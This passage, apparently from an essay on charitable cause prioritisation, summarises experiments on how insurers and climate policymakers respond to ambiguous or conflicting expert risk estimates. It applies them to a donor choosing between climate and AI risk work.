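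In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous and her co-authors asked American insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was well specified. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for fires they charged less. So there is no fixed adjustment for expert conflict that we could apply to every estimate. Insurers also have to stay solvent and make a profit, which gives them reasons for caution that a donor like Omar doesn't have.

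For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti ran an experiment with policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris and found that they were generally averse to ambiguity. The results suggest that this came from a dislike of unknown probabilities rather than from trouble combining probabilities in several stages, which can make an ambiguous bet look worse than it is. Policymakers' home countries and skill with numbers affected how they handled bets with several stages, but not how they handled ambiguity.

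These experiments are better evidence than podcast transcripts that people with the same information about probabilities can respond to it differently. They don't show whether these responses favour climate or AI work. Someone who hears one group say 20% and another say 0.12% faces the kind of conflict between experts that Smithson studied. An insurer would treat the danger as more expensive, which favours AI work, but a donor who dislikes disagreement among experts may decide that nobody in the field knows enough to spend her money well.
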